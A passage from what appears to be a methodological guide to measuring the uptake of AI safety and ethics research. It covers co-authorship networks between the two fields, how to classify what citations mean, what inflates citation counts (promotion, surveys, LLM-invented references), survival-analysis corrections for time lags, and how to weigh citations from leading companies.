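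Roytburg and Miller's other headline result is weaker. Their abstract, even in the final version published in July 2026, attributes more than 85% of the connections between the fields to 5% of papers, but the detailed results are about authors. The 5% of authors with the most co-authors lay on 88.1% of the shortest chains of collaborators between safety and ethics researchers. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 86.4%, so it mostly reflects the tendency of a few prolific people to connect the rest of a co-authorship network.

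Co-authorship distances within and between the two fields also differ less than Roytburg and Miller's word "schism" suggests. Chains of up to five co-authorship links connected 23.6% of pairs of safety researchers, 16.9% of pairs with one researcher from each field, and 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers. An ethics researcher was therefore slightly more likely to be within five links of a safety researcher than of another ethics researcher.

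### References between safety and ethics

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh came closer to measuring citation, though again only between safety and ethics. They had a language model read the full text of 3,536 papers and judge whether each one referred to the other field. It found no reference in 75% of ethics papers and 60% of safety papers. They checked the model's scores for how deeply papers engaged with the other field, but they don't report a separate check of these yes-or-no judgements.

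A paper counts as citing the other field even if it mentions that field only once in passing, so the share of papers that cite the field is not comparable with the share of references that go to it. Longer reference lists also make a mention more likely. If 2% of the available papers belong to the other field, a paper with 50 randomly chosen references has a 64% chance of citing at least one of them, and a paper with 20 has a 33% chance. Some of the difference between safety and ethics papers could come from the length of their reference lists, or from how many papers the other field had published when they were written.

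Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that most references between AI safety and AI ethics papers were superficial. They classed 95.4% of the papers as disengaged from the other field, including most of those that mentioned it. Of the remaining 163 papers, 72 presented both fields' concerns without engaging with the other field's positions, 59 combined the two fields to work on a problem, and 32 attacked the other field's approach.

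Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared the risks and remedies that papers discussed and found that the two fields nevertheless share many concerns, including opaque models, unreliable benchmarks, weak governance and the malicious use of AI. But only ethics papers dealt with people's ability to contest automated decisions, for example, and almost only safety papers dealt with tampering with a system's reward signal. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that concepts from one field get "rediscovered" in the other without any citation, so researchers may be solving the same problem twice.

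Contact between the fields also varies greatly by topic. Of the 91 papers that joined the two fields' work or attacked the other side, just under a third dealt with moral reasoning in AI systems, compared with about a tenth of the disengaged papers. None of the 91 dealt with making models robust against attack, compared with a fifth of the disengaged papers. If technical papers cite safety and ethics work just as unevenly, a single ratio for all of machine learning would average topics where such citations are routine with topics where they are very rare.

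## Judging what a citation means and what inflates the count

A technical paper that cites a safety paper may build on the work or only mention it in passing. A citation is perfunctory if it acknowledges a work without using its results or methods. The two classic accounts of why authors cite differ on which papers collect the most perfunctory citations.

### Debt and persuasion

The sociologist Robert Merton saw a citation as a way of acknowledging an intellectual debt. In *The Matthew Effect in Science, II* (1988), he argued that scientists own a discovery only in the sense that others credit them with it. They give their results away by publishing, and people who use the results credit them with a reference, which he called a "pellet of peer recognition". He accepted that authors sometimes include references for show, and that a reference gives recognition even when the citing author rejects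 the work. He also noted that some ideas become so familiar that people stop citing the source, as Meng and colleagues later found in physics.

Gilbert's *Referencing as Persuasion* (1977) treated references as a way to persuade readers. On this account, authors cite work that their readers already respect. Citing an obscure paper is less persuasive than citing a famous one, even if the author learned a lot from the obscure paper.

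If Merton is right, a highly cited paper has influenced many authors, and its count may even understate its influence. But if Gilbert is right, famous papers attract citations partly because they are famous, so counts exaggerate influence most for the most cited papers. People usually point to those papers as evidence that safety or ethics research has had an effect.

Bornmann and Daniel (2008), in *What do citation counts measure?*, reviewed studies of citing behaviour and reached a conclusion closer to Merton's. They found that authors cite for varied reasons, but not so randomly that citations stop being a reliable measure of impact. However, they judged the studies themselves scarcely reliable, since many had weak methods and were hard to replicate.

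### What authors say about their references

In *How status of research papers affects the way they are read and cited*, Teplitskiy, Duede and colleagues (2022) surveyed researchers about how much the works they cited had influenced their research choices. In early 2018 they emailed 63,049 authors of papers published in 2015 and asked each to rate the influence of two works in the paper's reference list, on a scale from "very minor" to "very major". They received 9,380 completed surveys covering 17,154 references in 15 fields.

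After excluding self-citations, Teplitskiy and colleagues found that 54% of the references had at most a minor influence, such as adding a sentence to the discussion. Only 17.6% had a major influence, meaning the cited work shaped a core part of the paper or motivated the whole project.

Citations to famous papers were more likely to reflect a major influence, the opposite of what the persuasion account predicts. The estimated probability that a citation reflected a major influence was 6.2% for a work with one citation, 15.6% for a work with 1,000 and 20.6% for a work with 10,000. Even for the most famous works, about four in five citations did not reflect a major influence. If the same rates held in AI, a safety paper with 1,000 citations would have strongly shaped only about 150 of the papers citing it.

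The survey's findings might not hold for AI research. Its 15 fields included telecommunications and electrical engineering but not computer science, and only about 15% of the authors contacted finished it. Teplitskiy and colleagues also sampled evenly across the range from little-cited to highly cited papers, whereas highly cited papers appear more often in real reference lists, so the true share of influential citations could be somewhat above 17.6%. The survey also asked only about influence on research papers, so it didn't measure influence on products.

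### Labelling citations by reading them

Surveying authors is slow, so most researchers judge a citation by reading the passage around it. Valenzuela, Ha and Etzioni (2015), in *Identifying Meaningful Citations*, had an expert label 465 citations between papers in computational linguistics. They illustrate the four labels with citations to a 2002 paper by Michael Collins on training language-processing programs:

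- **Related work:** the citing authors list Collins among several people who have tried a type of model.
- **Comparison:** they measure their own system against his.
- **Use:** they reimplement his program for tagging parts of speech.
- **Extension:** they build a new method on top of his.

Only 14.6% of the 465 citations were uses or extensions. A second expert labelled part of the set, and the two experts agreed 93.9% of the time on whether a citation was either type. This agreement rate is good but less impressive than it sounds, because two people labelling at random in the same proportions would agree about 75% of the time.

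Jurgens, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring the Evolution of a Scientific Field through Citation Frames*, labelled 1,969 citations from the same field. They classed 52% as background, 19% as uses, 17% as comparisons and 4% as extensions, and the rest gave a motivation or pointed to future work. They had searched for extra examples of the rarer types, including extensions, so these shares are only a rough guide to the field.

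The way a study labels citations affects how many it counts as uses. Valenzuela and colleagues count a comparison as incidental, but comparing a new defence against attacks with an older one often requires running the older one. Reporting comparisons separately is therefore safer. *Citing Less Critically* (2026) sorts citations into "supporting", "contrasting" and "mentioning". Its "supporting" label covers papers that use a method as well as papers that only agree with a finding, so the number of "supporting" citations is not a count of uses.

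### Automatic classification

Nobody can read every citation to thousands of papers, so researchers have trained programs to label citations. Valenzuela and colleagues built one that found 90% of the important citations, meaning those that use or extend the cited work. About 65% of the citations it flagged were important.

Suppose a safety paper has 1,000 citations, of which 146 are important. The program would flag 131 of those and about 71 others, giving a total of 202. An analyst who knows the error rates can correct this:

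202 × 0.65 ÷ 0.90 ≈ 146

The correction fails if the paper has a different mix of citations. If only 50 of the 1,000 were important, a program that mislabelled incidental citations at the same rate would flag about 124 as important, and the formula would give 90 instead of 50.

Jurgens and colleagues attempted the harder task of telling six types of citation apart. Their program scored 0.53 out of 1 on macro-F1, which combines the share of flagged items that are correct with the share of true items found, then averages the result over all the types. Many errors came from passages where the evidence lay outside the citing sentence. In one, the citing sentence seems to mention the image database ImageNet as background, and only the sentence before it shows that the authors built their own dataset from ImageNet.

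Language models do better, but not well enough to replace checking by hand. Koloveas, Chatzopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Predict Citation Intent?*, tested twelve open models and got best scores of about 0.65 on the six types and 0.78 on a simpler set of three. Bezerra and Amancio (2026), in *Does an LLM Need the Citation Sentence?*, tested eight open models and reached 0.62 and 0.76. Smaller programs they trained on labelled citations scored higher, at 0.70 and 0.85.

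The six-type results from Bezerra and Amancio come from only 92 citations. Both studies used models far smaller than today's best, so the scores probably understate what a language model can now do. A more lasting result is that all eight models did worse when given only the abstracts or author lists of the two papers, without the citing sentence. An analyst therefore needs the text of the citing papers, which many citation databases don't supply.

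### Sorting the citations in one safety paper

In 2016, Dario Amodei and colleagues published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which describes practical research problems such as reward hacking and suggests experiments on them. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes stricter standards of evidence for safety research and cites the 2016 paper five times in its opening sections.

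| Point for which Navaie cites Amodei and colleagues | Other works cited for the same point | Label |
|---|---|---|
| They helped develop the idea of alignment as a field concerned with preventing harm | 3 | Background |
| They catalogue safety failures that are hard to anticipate | 1 | Background |
| They recommend validating AI systems with accidents in mind | 0 | Background |
| Researchers should test safety claims with methods such as adversarial testing and formal verification | 4 | Background |
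| Alignment research must put worst-case safety ahead of average performance | 5 | Background |

None of the five passages criticises the 2016 paper, compares anything with it or uses a method from it. A passage would count as criticism if it argued that the paper's list of problems was misguided, and as a use if it reported the results of an experiment the paper suggested. A database records the five mentions as one citation, but they would add nothing to a count of uses.

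Valenzuela and colleagues found that the best single clue to a citation's importance was how many times the citing paper mentioned the cited work, especially when mentions were counted by section. That clue would mislead here, because Navaie mentions the 2016 paper repeatedly without applying it.

The labels could also understate influence. In the first passage, Navaie credits Amodei and colleagues with helping to develop an idea on which the whole argument depends, and might rate their influence as major if asked. Teplitskiy and colleagues warn that outside readers can overestimate how often citations are perfunctory, because authors don't always make clear in the text how much a source influenced them. Labelling passages is therefore better for finding uses of a method than for measuring the influence of an idea.

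Sorting makes less difference to the four papers mentioned earlier that cite the model card proposal. It lowers the count only from four to three, because all but Peng and colleagues' own study put the proposal into practice. But Peng and colleagues found the other three while looking for good examples of model cards, so the share of all citing papers that use the proposal is probably much lower.

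### Prestige and existing citations

A paper's citation count can rise because its authors become better known. Pierre Azoulay of MIT and his colleagues studied biomedical scientists who won a prestigious appointment at the Howard Hughes Medical Institute. According to The Hospitalist's *Researcher status affects paper popularity, study suggests*, citations to their existing papers rose 12% above the expected level after the appointment, and the effect was much larger for papers published shortly before the appointment. Some of the extra citations may have come from people who discovered the work through the appointment and used it, but the papers were already out, so better research can't explain the rise.

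Merton describes a study of physicists by Stephen Cole that supports the same conclusion. Among papers of similar quality, those by better-known physicists were more likely to be cited within a year. Physicists who were not yet well known also benefited from working in a highly rated department. Cole judged quality by later citations, which may also reflect reputation, so the study is better evidence of how quickly papers are recognized than of how much recognition they deserve.

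Existing citations also affect how people judge a paper. Teplitskiy and colleagues showed a random 15% of their respondents each work's citation count and rank before asking them to rate its quality. This lowered ratings by around 0.2 standard deviations for works in the less-cited half of their field, but made no substantial difference for works in the top half. The respondents had already cited these works, so the effect could be larger on people who are still deciding what to read. Two equally useful safety papers could therefore end up with different citation counts because one was cited more early on.

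### Promotion on social media

In *Position*, Weissburg, Arora and colleagues (2024) compiled a dataset of more than 8,000 papers that AK and Aran Komatsuzaki had shared on their popular X accounts between December 2018 and October 2023. Where a suitable match existed, they paired each paper with one that the account had not shared, from the same year and the same conference or journal, with a similar topic, number of authors and author citation record.

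| Account | Matched papers | Median citations, shared papers | Median citations, matched papers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AK | 6,890 | 24 | 14 | 1.7 |
| Komatsuzaki | 955 | 31 | 12 | 2.6 |

Weissburg and colleagues describe the median citation counts for shared papers as two to three times higher, which slightly overstates the difference for the papers AK shared. The gap is still large. Promotion may cause citations, or the two men may be good at spotting papers that would have been cited often anyway. They can't have chosen papers for their high citation counts, because they shared half of them within a day of release and 95% within a week, but they could have recognised a promising result or a well-known laboratory.

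Weissburg and colleagues tested whether the shared papers were better by comparing the scores conference reviewers gave to both papers in a pair. They found no significant difference, but had scores for only 939 of 7,222 pairs. Reviewers may also undervalue qualities that attract citations, such as working code or a method that is easy to reuse. The matching didn't account for the authors' institutions or other publicity.

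Weissburg and colleagues also used the review scores to estimate the effect of sharing:

effect = gap in the share of highly cited papers − gap in the share of highly scored papers

Shared papers were 19 percentage points more likely than other papers to be in the top half for citations. If they had also been 3 points more likely to be in the top half for review scores (an invented figure), subtracting that gap would give an estimated effect of sharing of 16 points. The real estimates shrank after this adjustment but stayed above zero. The method assumes that hidden qualities raise review scores and citations by the same amount. If citing authors value a quality more than reviewers do, its effect would be wrongly attributed to sharing.

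An experiment that promoted randomly chosen papers would show whether promotion causes extra citations. Weissburg and colleagues mention randomised trials in other fields that found no significant effect on citations, although the accounts in earlier research had far fewer followers. Promotion probably causes some of the extra citations in AI, but the matched study can't show how many.

The extra citations a paper receives after being shared online may reflect actual use, since an engineer may learn of a useful safety method from a post and adopt it. To find out, someone would have to sort the citations to shared and unshared papers by whether the citing work uses the research or only mentions it. If the shared papers had twice as many citations but the same number of uses, promotion would have inflated the count.

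### Survey articles and citation trading

A survey article summarises a field and may cite hundreds of papers without using a method from any of them. Safety papers in a fast-growing area can collect dozens of citations this way. Surveys can also lower a paper's count, because later authors may cite the survey instead of the original. An analyst interested in technical use should report citations from surveys separately.

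Longer reference lists also inflate citation counts. Jurgens and colleagues found that when the main computational linguistics conferences stopped limiting the length of reference lists, around 2010, authors added proportionally more references that had nothing to do with methods. A rise in citations after such a change is weak evidence of influence.

Some authors cite each other's papers by agreement, and some add references because an editor or reviewer has pressed them to. Frequent mutual citation is only weak evidence of an agreement in a field as small as AI safety, where people working on the same problem have good reason to cite one another. Reading the citing passages helps, because traded citations are more likely to appear in long lists and to have little to do with the surrounding sentence. Companies can also raise their citation counts by citing their own papers.

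### References from language models

Authors now often use language models to find references, and the models sometimes invent them. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers against several databases. Some real references always fail to match because of formatting errors or gaps in the databases, so the researchers took the failure rate from before language models were widely used as a baseline and treated the rise above it as an estimate of invented references.

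Zhao and colleagues estimated that by August 2025, 0.39% of references in arXiv preprints were invented, as were 1.91% in SSRN, a collection of preprints in law and the social sciences. They put the total for 2025 at 146,932 invented references across the four collections they studied. Most affected papers contained only a few among many real ones, and checks before publication caught few of them. About 79% of those submitted to arXiv got past its moderators.

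Invented references have also appeared at conferences that publish safety research. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, found them in nearly 300 papers from three language-processing conferences in 2024 and 2025, with half of those papers coming from the most recent, EMNLP 2025. *The Case of the Mysterious Citations* (2026) reports that GPTZero, which makes tools for detecting AI-written text, found more than 100 invented references in papers published at NeurIPS. At the main conference on computing education, Denny, Hua and Barbre (2026), in *Testing Our Foundations*, confirmed 3 invented references in 2025 and 17 in 2026.

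Invented references barely inflate the citation counts of real safety papers, because they point to papers that don't exist. As *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) explains, a model may also cite a real paper with the wrong authors, title or year, and a database may then fail to credit the paper, which lowers its count.

For anyone counting citations, the real papers a language model suggests are a bigger problem than the ones it invents, because an author can cite a real paper without reading it. Zhao and colleagues found that the real references in papers that also contained invented ones went to prominent authors more often than the references in similar papers did. This is only suggestive, because nobody knows which of the references came from a model.

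*When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (2026) reports a more controlled test. Models chose a small, fixed maximum number of papers to cite from lists of real ones, with no signs of the papers' prestige. Models from different companies favoured the same papers, based on their titles and abstracts. Experts given the same lists showed no shared preference of this kind. The test covered one topic and didn't track whether the choices appeared in published papers. But if authors accept such suggestions, a safety paper whose abstract the models favour could gain citations in many papers at once.

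Analysts can look for inflation in a paper's citation count by sampling citations from before and after 2023 and comparing the share that use the paper's work. Suppose a safety paper received 40 citations in 2022, 8 of which used its work, and 120 in 2026, 9 of which did. Its citations tripled while its use in research hardly changed. Language models may have caused the increase, but promotion and new survey articles could produce the same pattern.

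## Allowing for time lags

A safety paper with three citations has probably had little influence if it came out in 2018, but it may be doing well if it came out last month. Public signs that someone used a result also take time to appear, so an analyst who counts too early can mistake the delay for a lack of interest.

### How the delays add up

Suppose researchers discover a way to detect reward hacking in January 2021 and publish it in January 2022. Engineers at a company adopt the method in January 2023, and a year later the company applies for a patent that cites the paper. A patent typically takes 24 to 30 months from filing to grant, according to Septiandri and colleagues, so this one would be granted between January and July 2026. Anyone counting granted patents would not see the method until at least three years after the engineers started using it.

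Outsiders rarely know when a company adopted a method, so studies measure the time from publication to a citation or some other public record. The model card proposal came out as a preprint in 2018 and at a conference in 2019, so its measured lag can differ by a year depending on which date a study uses.

First citations usually come quickly. *Assessing the varying level of impact measurement accuracy* (2018) found that 66.7% of the 2001 Italian biology papers it followed had at least one citation by the end of 2003, and 77.8% did by the end of 2008. A third of the papers still uncited at the end of 2003 were therefore cited within the next five years. Computing papers seem less likely to go uncited for long, as *Citation Analysis of Computer Systems Papers* (2023) found that only 1.5% of its sample had no citations after five years. The share of uncited papers depends strongly on how long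 one watches, as *Uncited papers are not unread* (2020) points out, so it means little without the papers' ages.

### Choosing a citation window

A citation window is the period after publication in which an analyst counts citations. With a three-year window, papers from 2018 and 2023 each have three years to collect citations, so the older one gains no advantage from its age.

Citation counts understate the influence of recent papers unless every paper is given the same number of years to collect citations. Ahmed and colleagues noticed that patents cited fewer of the newer papers in their data, for both responsible and conventional AI research. They suggest this is because research takes time to reach commercial patents and their data include only patents already granted. They accept that they may have underestimated how much responsible AI research informs products. Their comparison with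 conventional AI research is more reliable because both kinds of paper face these delays, but it would still be biased against responsible AI research if those papers were newer on average.

Data that end too early can also make lags look shorter than they are. In *Measuring artificial intelligence* (2022), the average lag between an AI patent and the later patents citing it was shorter in the most recent decade because the data ended in 2019. A patent from 2015 could show a lag of at most four years.

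A long window captures late citations but excludes new papers. In 2026, a ten-year window leaves out everything published after 2016, the year *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* appeared. That removes most of the field, because Silva found that the number of safety papers grew rapidly after 2020. By the time a ten-year count is complete, engineers may also have replaced the models the paper was about. Reporting both a two-year and a five-year count is a reasonable compromise, as long as the five-year count excludes papers less than five years old.

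### Dividing citations by age

Ahmed and colleagues adjust for age without using a window. They divide each paper's citations, *c*, by the number of calendar years in which it could have received them:

w = c ÷ (current year − publication year + 1)

Take two papers counted in 2026. One has received 30 citations since 2022, and the other 90 since 2018:

30 ÷ (2026 − 2022 + 1) = 6

90 ÷ (2026 − 2018 + 1) = 10

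The older paper has three times as many citations and still scores higher, but by less than a factor of two. Adding 1 avoids dividing by zero for papers published in the current year. It also counts the year of publication as a full year, so a paper published in December has its citations divided by two in January.

The formula works best if citations arrive at a steady rate, which they usually don't. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* found that AI papers most often cite work that is two years old, and that citations to older work then fall off sharply. An invented paper that follows roughly this pattern gets a different score depending on when the analyst looks:

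| Years since publication | New citations that year | Total citations | Age-weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 10 | 12 | 6.0 |
| 2 | 18 | 30 | 10.0 |
| 4 | 6 | 46 | 9.2 |
| 8 | 1 | 54 | 6.0 |

The score favours papers that have just passed their peak over brand-new and old ones. It also doesn't show when the citations came. If the 2018 paper in the first example had only 20 citations by the end of 2022, the 2022 paper did better at the same age, yet the formula still gives 10 and 6.

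Ahmed and colleagues used the scores to check their comparison of firms and universities by adding up the scores of each institution's papers. The gap in responsible AI research stayed about the same size. The formula treats both groups alike, so its flaws would matter mainly if one group's papers were newer. That is possible, because more firms have started publishing responsible AI research since 2018.

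### Papers that are still waiting

Age weighting helps with citation counts, but the time until a paper's first citation needs a different method, because some papers will still be uncited when the data end. This is right-censoring, in which observation stops before an event that may still happen.

*The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia* (2025) deals with the same problem in measuring how long Wikipedia's editors take to remove or flag citations to retracted papers. Many citations were still uncorrected when data collection ended on October 24, 2024. The study keeps them in the analysis and records each as uncorrected until at least that date.

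The usual tool for such data is the Kaplan–Meier estimate. As *Quantifying Attrition in Science* (2024) explains, it multiplies together the chances of getting through each successive period without the event. Septiandri and colleagues write it as:

S(t) = product of (1 − dᵢ ÷ nᵢ) over all times up to t

Here S(t) is the estimated share of papers that no patent has cited by time t, dᵢ is the number first cited by a patent at time i, and nᵢ is the number still under observation and not yet cited by a patent just before time i.

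In a hypothetical set of ten papers, patents first cite two in year 1, one in year 2 and one in year 4. Three others are newer, so they can be observed only through year 2, and no patent has cited them by then. The last three have no patent citations through year 4.

| Year | Papers waiting and under observation | First cited that year | Chance of staying uncited | Estimated share still uncited |
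|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2 | 8/10 | 80% |
| 2 | 8 | 1 | 7/8 | 70% |
| 3 | 4 | 0 | 4/4 | 70% |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 3/4 | 52.5% |

The estimated share cited by year 4 is therefore 47.5%. A simple count gives 4 out of 10, or 40%, because it treats the three newer papers as if they had gone uncited for all four years. Leaving those three out gives 4 out of 7, or 57%, which is too high because it ignores the two years they went uncited.

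The method assumes that the three newer papers would have been cited at the same rate as the four that stayed under observation. This is doubtful in AI because newer papers deal with different technology and companies may have changed how often they patent. The estimate for later years can also depend on very few papers. In the example, a single citation in year 4 changes it by 17.5 percentage points.

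### Measured lags to patents

Published averages for the time from paper to patent range from less than 4 years to more than 10, partly because they measure different things. *Basic research takes an average of 3.7 years to be cited* (2023), from the news service Science|Business, covers projects that the European Research Council funded between 2007 and 2016. Northwestern University's magazine Kellogg Insight describes a study by Ahmadpoor and Jones of patents and papers across the sciences. *Scientific and Technological Developments in Brain-Computer Interfaces* covers devices that connect brains to computers. *Breaking Out of the Ivory Tower* (Cao, Lu and colleagues, 2023) covers research on human–computer interaction.

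| Research | End point | Average lag |
|---|---|---|
| European Research Council projects | Patent application | 3.7 years |
| Many scientific fields | Patent application | About 6 years |
| Brain–computer interfaces | Patent grant | 8.8 years |
| Human–computer interaction | Patent grant | 10.5 years |

The choice of end point alone accounts for two years or more of the difference between the top and bottom rows. Cao and colleagues describe theirs as the issue date in one place and the filing date in another. They also found that the lag varied with who supplied the reference, averaging 11.8 years for inventors and 6 years for patent examiners. The inventors' references are better evidence of what the inventors knew, so the longer figure is more relevant to uptake.

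All four averages cover only papers that patents have already cited. Among the ten invented papers, the four that were cited had an average lag of 2 years, but the Kaplan–Meier estimate of the share cited was still below half after 4 years. The European figure is especially likely to be too low because the projects were recent and patent applications had cited only 40% of them, so any citations still to come will have longer lags.

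Cao and colleagues also found that the lag had generally grown over time, with a slight fall in recent years. We should expect some growth, because a young field has only recent papers to cite. For the same reason, patents that cite safety research now will mostly show short lags, so short lags would not mean that companies adopt the research quickly.

### Lags longer than the data

Septiandri and colleagues reported in 2024 that the responsible AI papers they studied take about 1 year on average to reach a code repository and more than 8 years to reach a patent. They used the Kaplan–Meier method, and the "average" appears to be the time at which the estimated share of papers that have reached a repository or patent is half, a level they mark on their graphs.

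Septiandri and colleagues studied papers from 2015 to 2022 and patents up to 2022, so they could not have followed any paper for much more than seven years. "More than 8 years" therefore most likely means that the estimated share of papers reaching a patent was still below half when the data ended. If so, 8 years is a minimum. The real figure could be 9 years or 50, or half of the papers might never reach a patent. Elsewhere they write "up to 8 years", which wrongly presents the minimum as a maximum.

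The time taken for half of a topic's papers to have a repository needs similar care, because it depends on how many papers ever have one as well as on how quickly code is released. For fairness and accountability, it can be more than 5 years. Just under half of the papers on those two topics had a repository, compared with just over half for privacy, explainability and sustainability. A small difference like this can produce a large difference in the time taken to reach half, even if the code that does appear comes out just as fast.

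Septiandri and colleagues also removed papers with fewer citations than years since publication. A paper from 2015 needed about eight citations to stay in the sample, while one from 2022 needed about one. Only the more cited older papers remained, and the late part of the estimate is probably too optimistic because it depends entirely on them.

Researchers can study longer lags by including older papers. Some of the same researchers did this in *Measuring how computer science research translates into innovation and development* (2025), which covers 200,000 papers from 1980 to 2022. After correcting for the papers' different ages, they found lags of 10 to 15 years for patents and 5 years for repositories in computer vision and language processing. For papers in top general science journals, the lag was 30 years.

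These longer lags fall within the 42 years of data, but only old papers can provide evidence of them. A 15-year lag could appear by 2022 only in papers published by 2007, before deep learning transformed the field, and a 30-year lag only in papers from 1992 or earlier. The repository figure has a further problem because GitHub opened only in 2008. A paper from 1995 had to wait at least 13 years for a repository there, however useful its method was. This could be one reason the estimate is 5 years here but 1 year for responsible AI papers, all of which came out after GitHub opened.

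Patents had cited only about 7% of the papers, which is also hard to reconcile with a typical lag of 10 to 15 years for all of them. That lag may mainly describe the papers that patents do cite. It is good evidence that the delay is long, but we can't use it to predict when patents might cite a safety paper from 2023.

If no paper is old enough, the analyst has to assume how the chance of a first citation changes with age. Suppose patents have cited 10% of a group of papers after seven years. If the yearly chance stays constant for papers not yet cited, half will have a patent citation after about 46 years. If that chance instead rises in proportion to a paper's age, half will have one after about 18 years. Both assumptions fit the 10% figure, so the analyst can't tell from it which is right. If the chance falls as the work goes out of date, the share may never reach half.

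### Papers recognised late

Some papers go almost unnoticed for years before researchers begin to cite them often. Bibliometricians call these sleeping beauties. *Sleeping Beauties Cited in Patents* (2016) examined 389 of them in physics and found that patents had cited 62. The first patent citation came an average of 13.7 years after publication, with a range of 1 to 29 years. *Paper-Patent Citation Linkages as Early Signs for Predicting Delayed Recognized Knowledge* (2019) found a median lag of 14 years among 99 late-recognised papers that patents had cited, and a lag of 41 years for one of them.

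The 2016 study also found that the average lag seemed to fall by about five years across papers published between 1980 and 1994. The data's cutoff date could explain some of that fall, because the newest papers had 14 fewer years than the oldest in which a long lag could appear.

Patents sometimes cite a paper before academic papers do. *Do younger Sleeping Beauties prefer a technological prince?* describes a 1991 paper by Katevenis and colleagues on a new type of switch chip. A patent that later proved influential cited the paper after two years, but researchers did not start citing it much until three years after that. An analyst who counted only academic citations in 1994 would have missed the paper's technological importance.

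These studies selected papers because they were recognised late, so they don't show how common late recognition is. Safety research might produce more late-recognised papers than most fields, since some of it concerns systems that don't exist yet. A low citation count after five years is therefore weaker evidence against a paper on supervising highly capable agents than against a paper on a fault in a current model.

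### The shrinking age of references

Older safety papers also compete for citations with a growing supply of new work. *Forgotten Knowledge* (Singh, Rungta and colleagues, 2023) analysed about 71,500 papers on language processing. About 62% of the works these papers cited came from the previous five years, and 17% were more than ten years old. The median age of cited papers rose from 1990 to 2014 and then began to fall.

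*Is there really a Citation Age Bias in NLP?* (Nguyen and Eger, 2024) found the same trend across AI. In about 300,000 preprints from 15 fields, the average age of references in AI subfields fell from above 12 years in 2013 to below 7 in 2022. *Citation Amnesia* (Wahle, Ruas and colleagues, 2024), which used a dataset of about 240 million papers, found much smaller declines from earlier peaks, of 12.8% in language processing and 5.5% in machine learning.

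The studies disagree about why references are getting younger. Nguyen and Eger think it is because these fields produce new knowledge at ever shorter intervals, and simple arithmetic partly supports this view. If a field's output grows by 21% a year, papers from the latest five years make up about 61% of everything it has published. Authors who picked references at random would then cite almost as much recent work as Singh and colleagues found. But Wahle and colleagues controlled for the growing number of papers and still found that references grew younger, so growth is probably not the whole explanation.

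Falling citations to an old safety paper are weak evidence that people have stopped using its method. Engineers can keep using the method long after authors have started citing newer versions.

Industry-funded papers cite slightly newer work than other papers do. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, from December 2025, compared the average age of references in papers from 2018 to 2022. It was 4.79 years for industry-funded papers, 4.92 for papers with other funding, and 5.03 or 5.08 for papers with none (the study gives both figures). The largest gap is about three months, and some of it could come from subject matter, because industry funds a larger share of papers in language processing than in other subfields. A difference this small can't explain why a company's researchers would overlook a five-year-old safety paper.

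## Using citations from leading institutions as a sign of uptake

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic build AI systems that huge numbers of people use, so a citation from one of their researchers can look like much better evidence of uptake than a citation from a university. The argument has four steps:

1. A few leading companies build the most widely used AI systems.
2. Researchers at those companies cite a safety paper.
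3. The researchers therefore use the paper's results.
4. The companies' systems therefore reflect the paper.

Some people also run the argument in reverse, and infer from a lack of company citations that companies have ignored the research.

The first step is broadly true, although studies often choose leading companies based on the research they publish, not the systems they sell. The second is easy to check if the database covers the companies' papers. The third and fourth are much weaker, because a company researcher can cite a paper in passing and may have no say in what the company sells. The reverse argument fails because companies can use research without publishing anything that cites it.

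### Why company citations might count for more

The best argument for giving company citations extra weight comes from innovation research on absorptive capacity, a firm's ability to recognise, take in and apply outside knowledge. Firms develop this ability partly by doing their own research. Fairness researchers at a company, for example, can judge whether a new test for bias is sound, reproduce it, adapt it to the company's data and explain it to engineers. Without them, the company may never hear of the test or may fail to make it work. A citation from a company researcher therefore suggests that someone there knows the paper and has the skill to apply it.

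Ahmed and colleagues make this case for responsible AI research, and their data give it some support. IBM, Google and Microsoft publish such research at rates comparable to those of elite universities, and they are also the companies whose patents cite it most. But all three are very large, and size alone could explain why they lead in both publications and patent citations.

If the theory is right, most firms are badly placed to use the research. Ahmed and colleagues started with 1,771 firms that held at least one US patent in AI. Only 519 of them had published an AI paper between 2010 and 2022, and about 179 of those (34.5%), or roughly a tenth of the original group, had published any responsible AI research. The rest may still use some of it, since a small company can get a bias test from a free software library without employing anyone who reads the papers.

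Citations from leading institutions are the strongest evidence of uptake when the people citing a paper also build the system, as with the teams that wrote model cards for Llama 2 and InstructGPT. In those cases, the citing researchers clearly had some influence on the product.

### How studies choose leading institutions

A study can call an institution "leading" because of its size, prestige, research output or citations. Ahmed and colleagues chose the 100 firms with the most conventional AI papers. The other main comparison, *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025), covers five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Washington). Strauss and colleagues say they picked these eleven for their "significant research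 contributions in the field", but give no threshold.

Neither rule selects companies by how many people use their systems. Both rules would exclude a firm that runs a popular chatbot but publishes nothing, even if its engineers had read many safety papers.

The argument is circular if the leading institutions are chosen by citation counts, because a citation from one of them then shows only that a much-cited institution cited the paper. Suppose an analyst calls a laboratory "leading" once its papers have 1,000 citations. Two laboratories have 600 citations each from outsiders, and then each cites the other 500 times. Both now have 1,100 and qualify, so the 1,000 citations between them count as citations "from leading institutions", even though neither laboratory has changed anything it builds.

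The choice of institutions can even reverse a finding. Strauss and colleagues found that safety and reliability papers made up about 16% of the companies' research on generative AI and 12% of the universities'. Ahmed and colleagues found the opposite pattern for responsible AI. Both results can be correct because the studies cover different work and different companies. Strauss and colleagues count work on alignment and on testing models, which companies do a great deal of, and two of their five companies are OpenAI and Anthropic. The 100 firms in Ahmed and colleagues' study include many that have never trained a large language model, and the data on them stop in 2022, before most of the growth in safety research. A writer could therefore cite one study to claim that leading companies neglect the subject, or the other to claim that they dominate it.

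### Citations to companies and citations by companies

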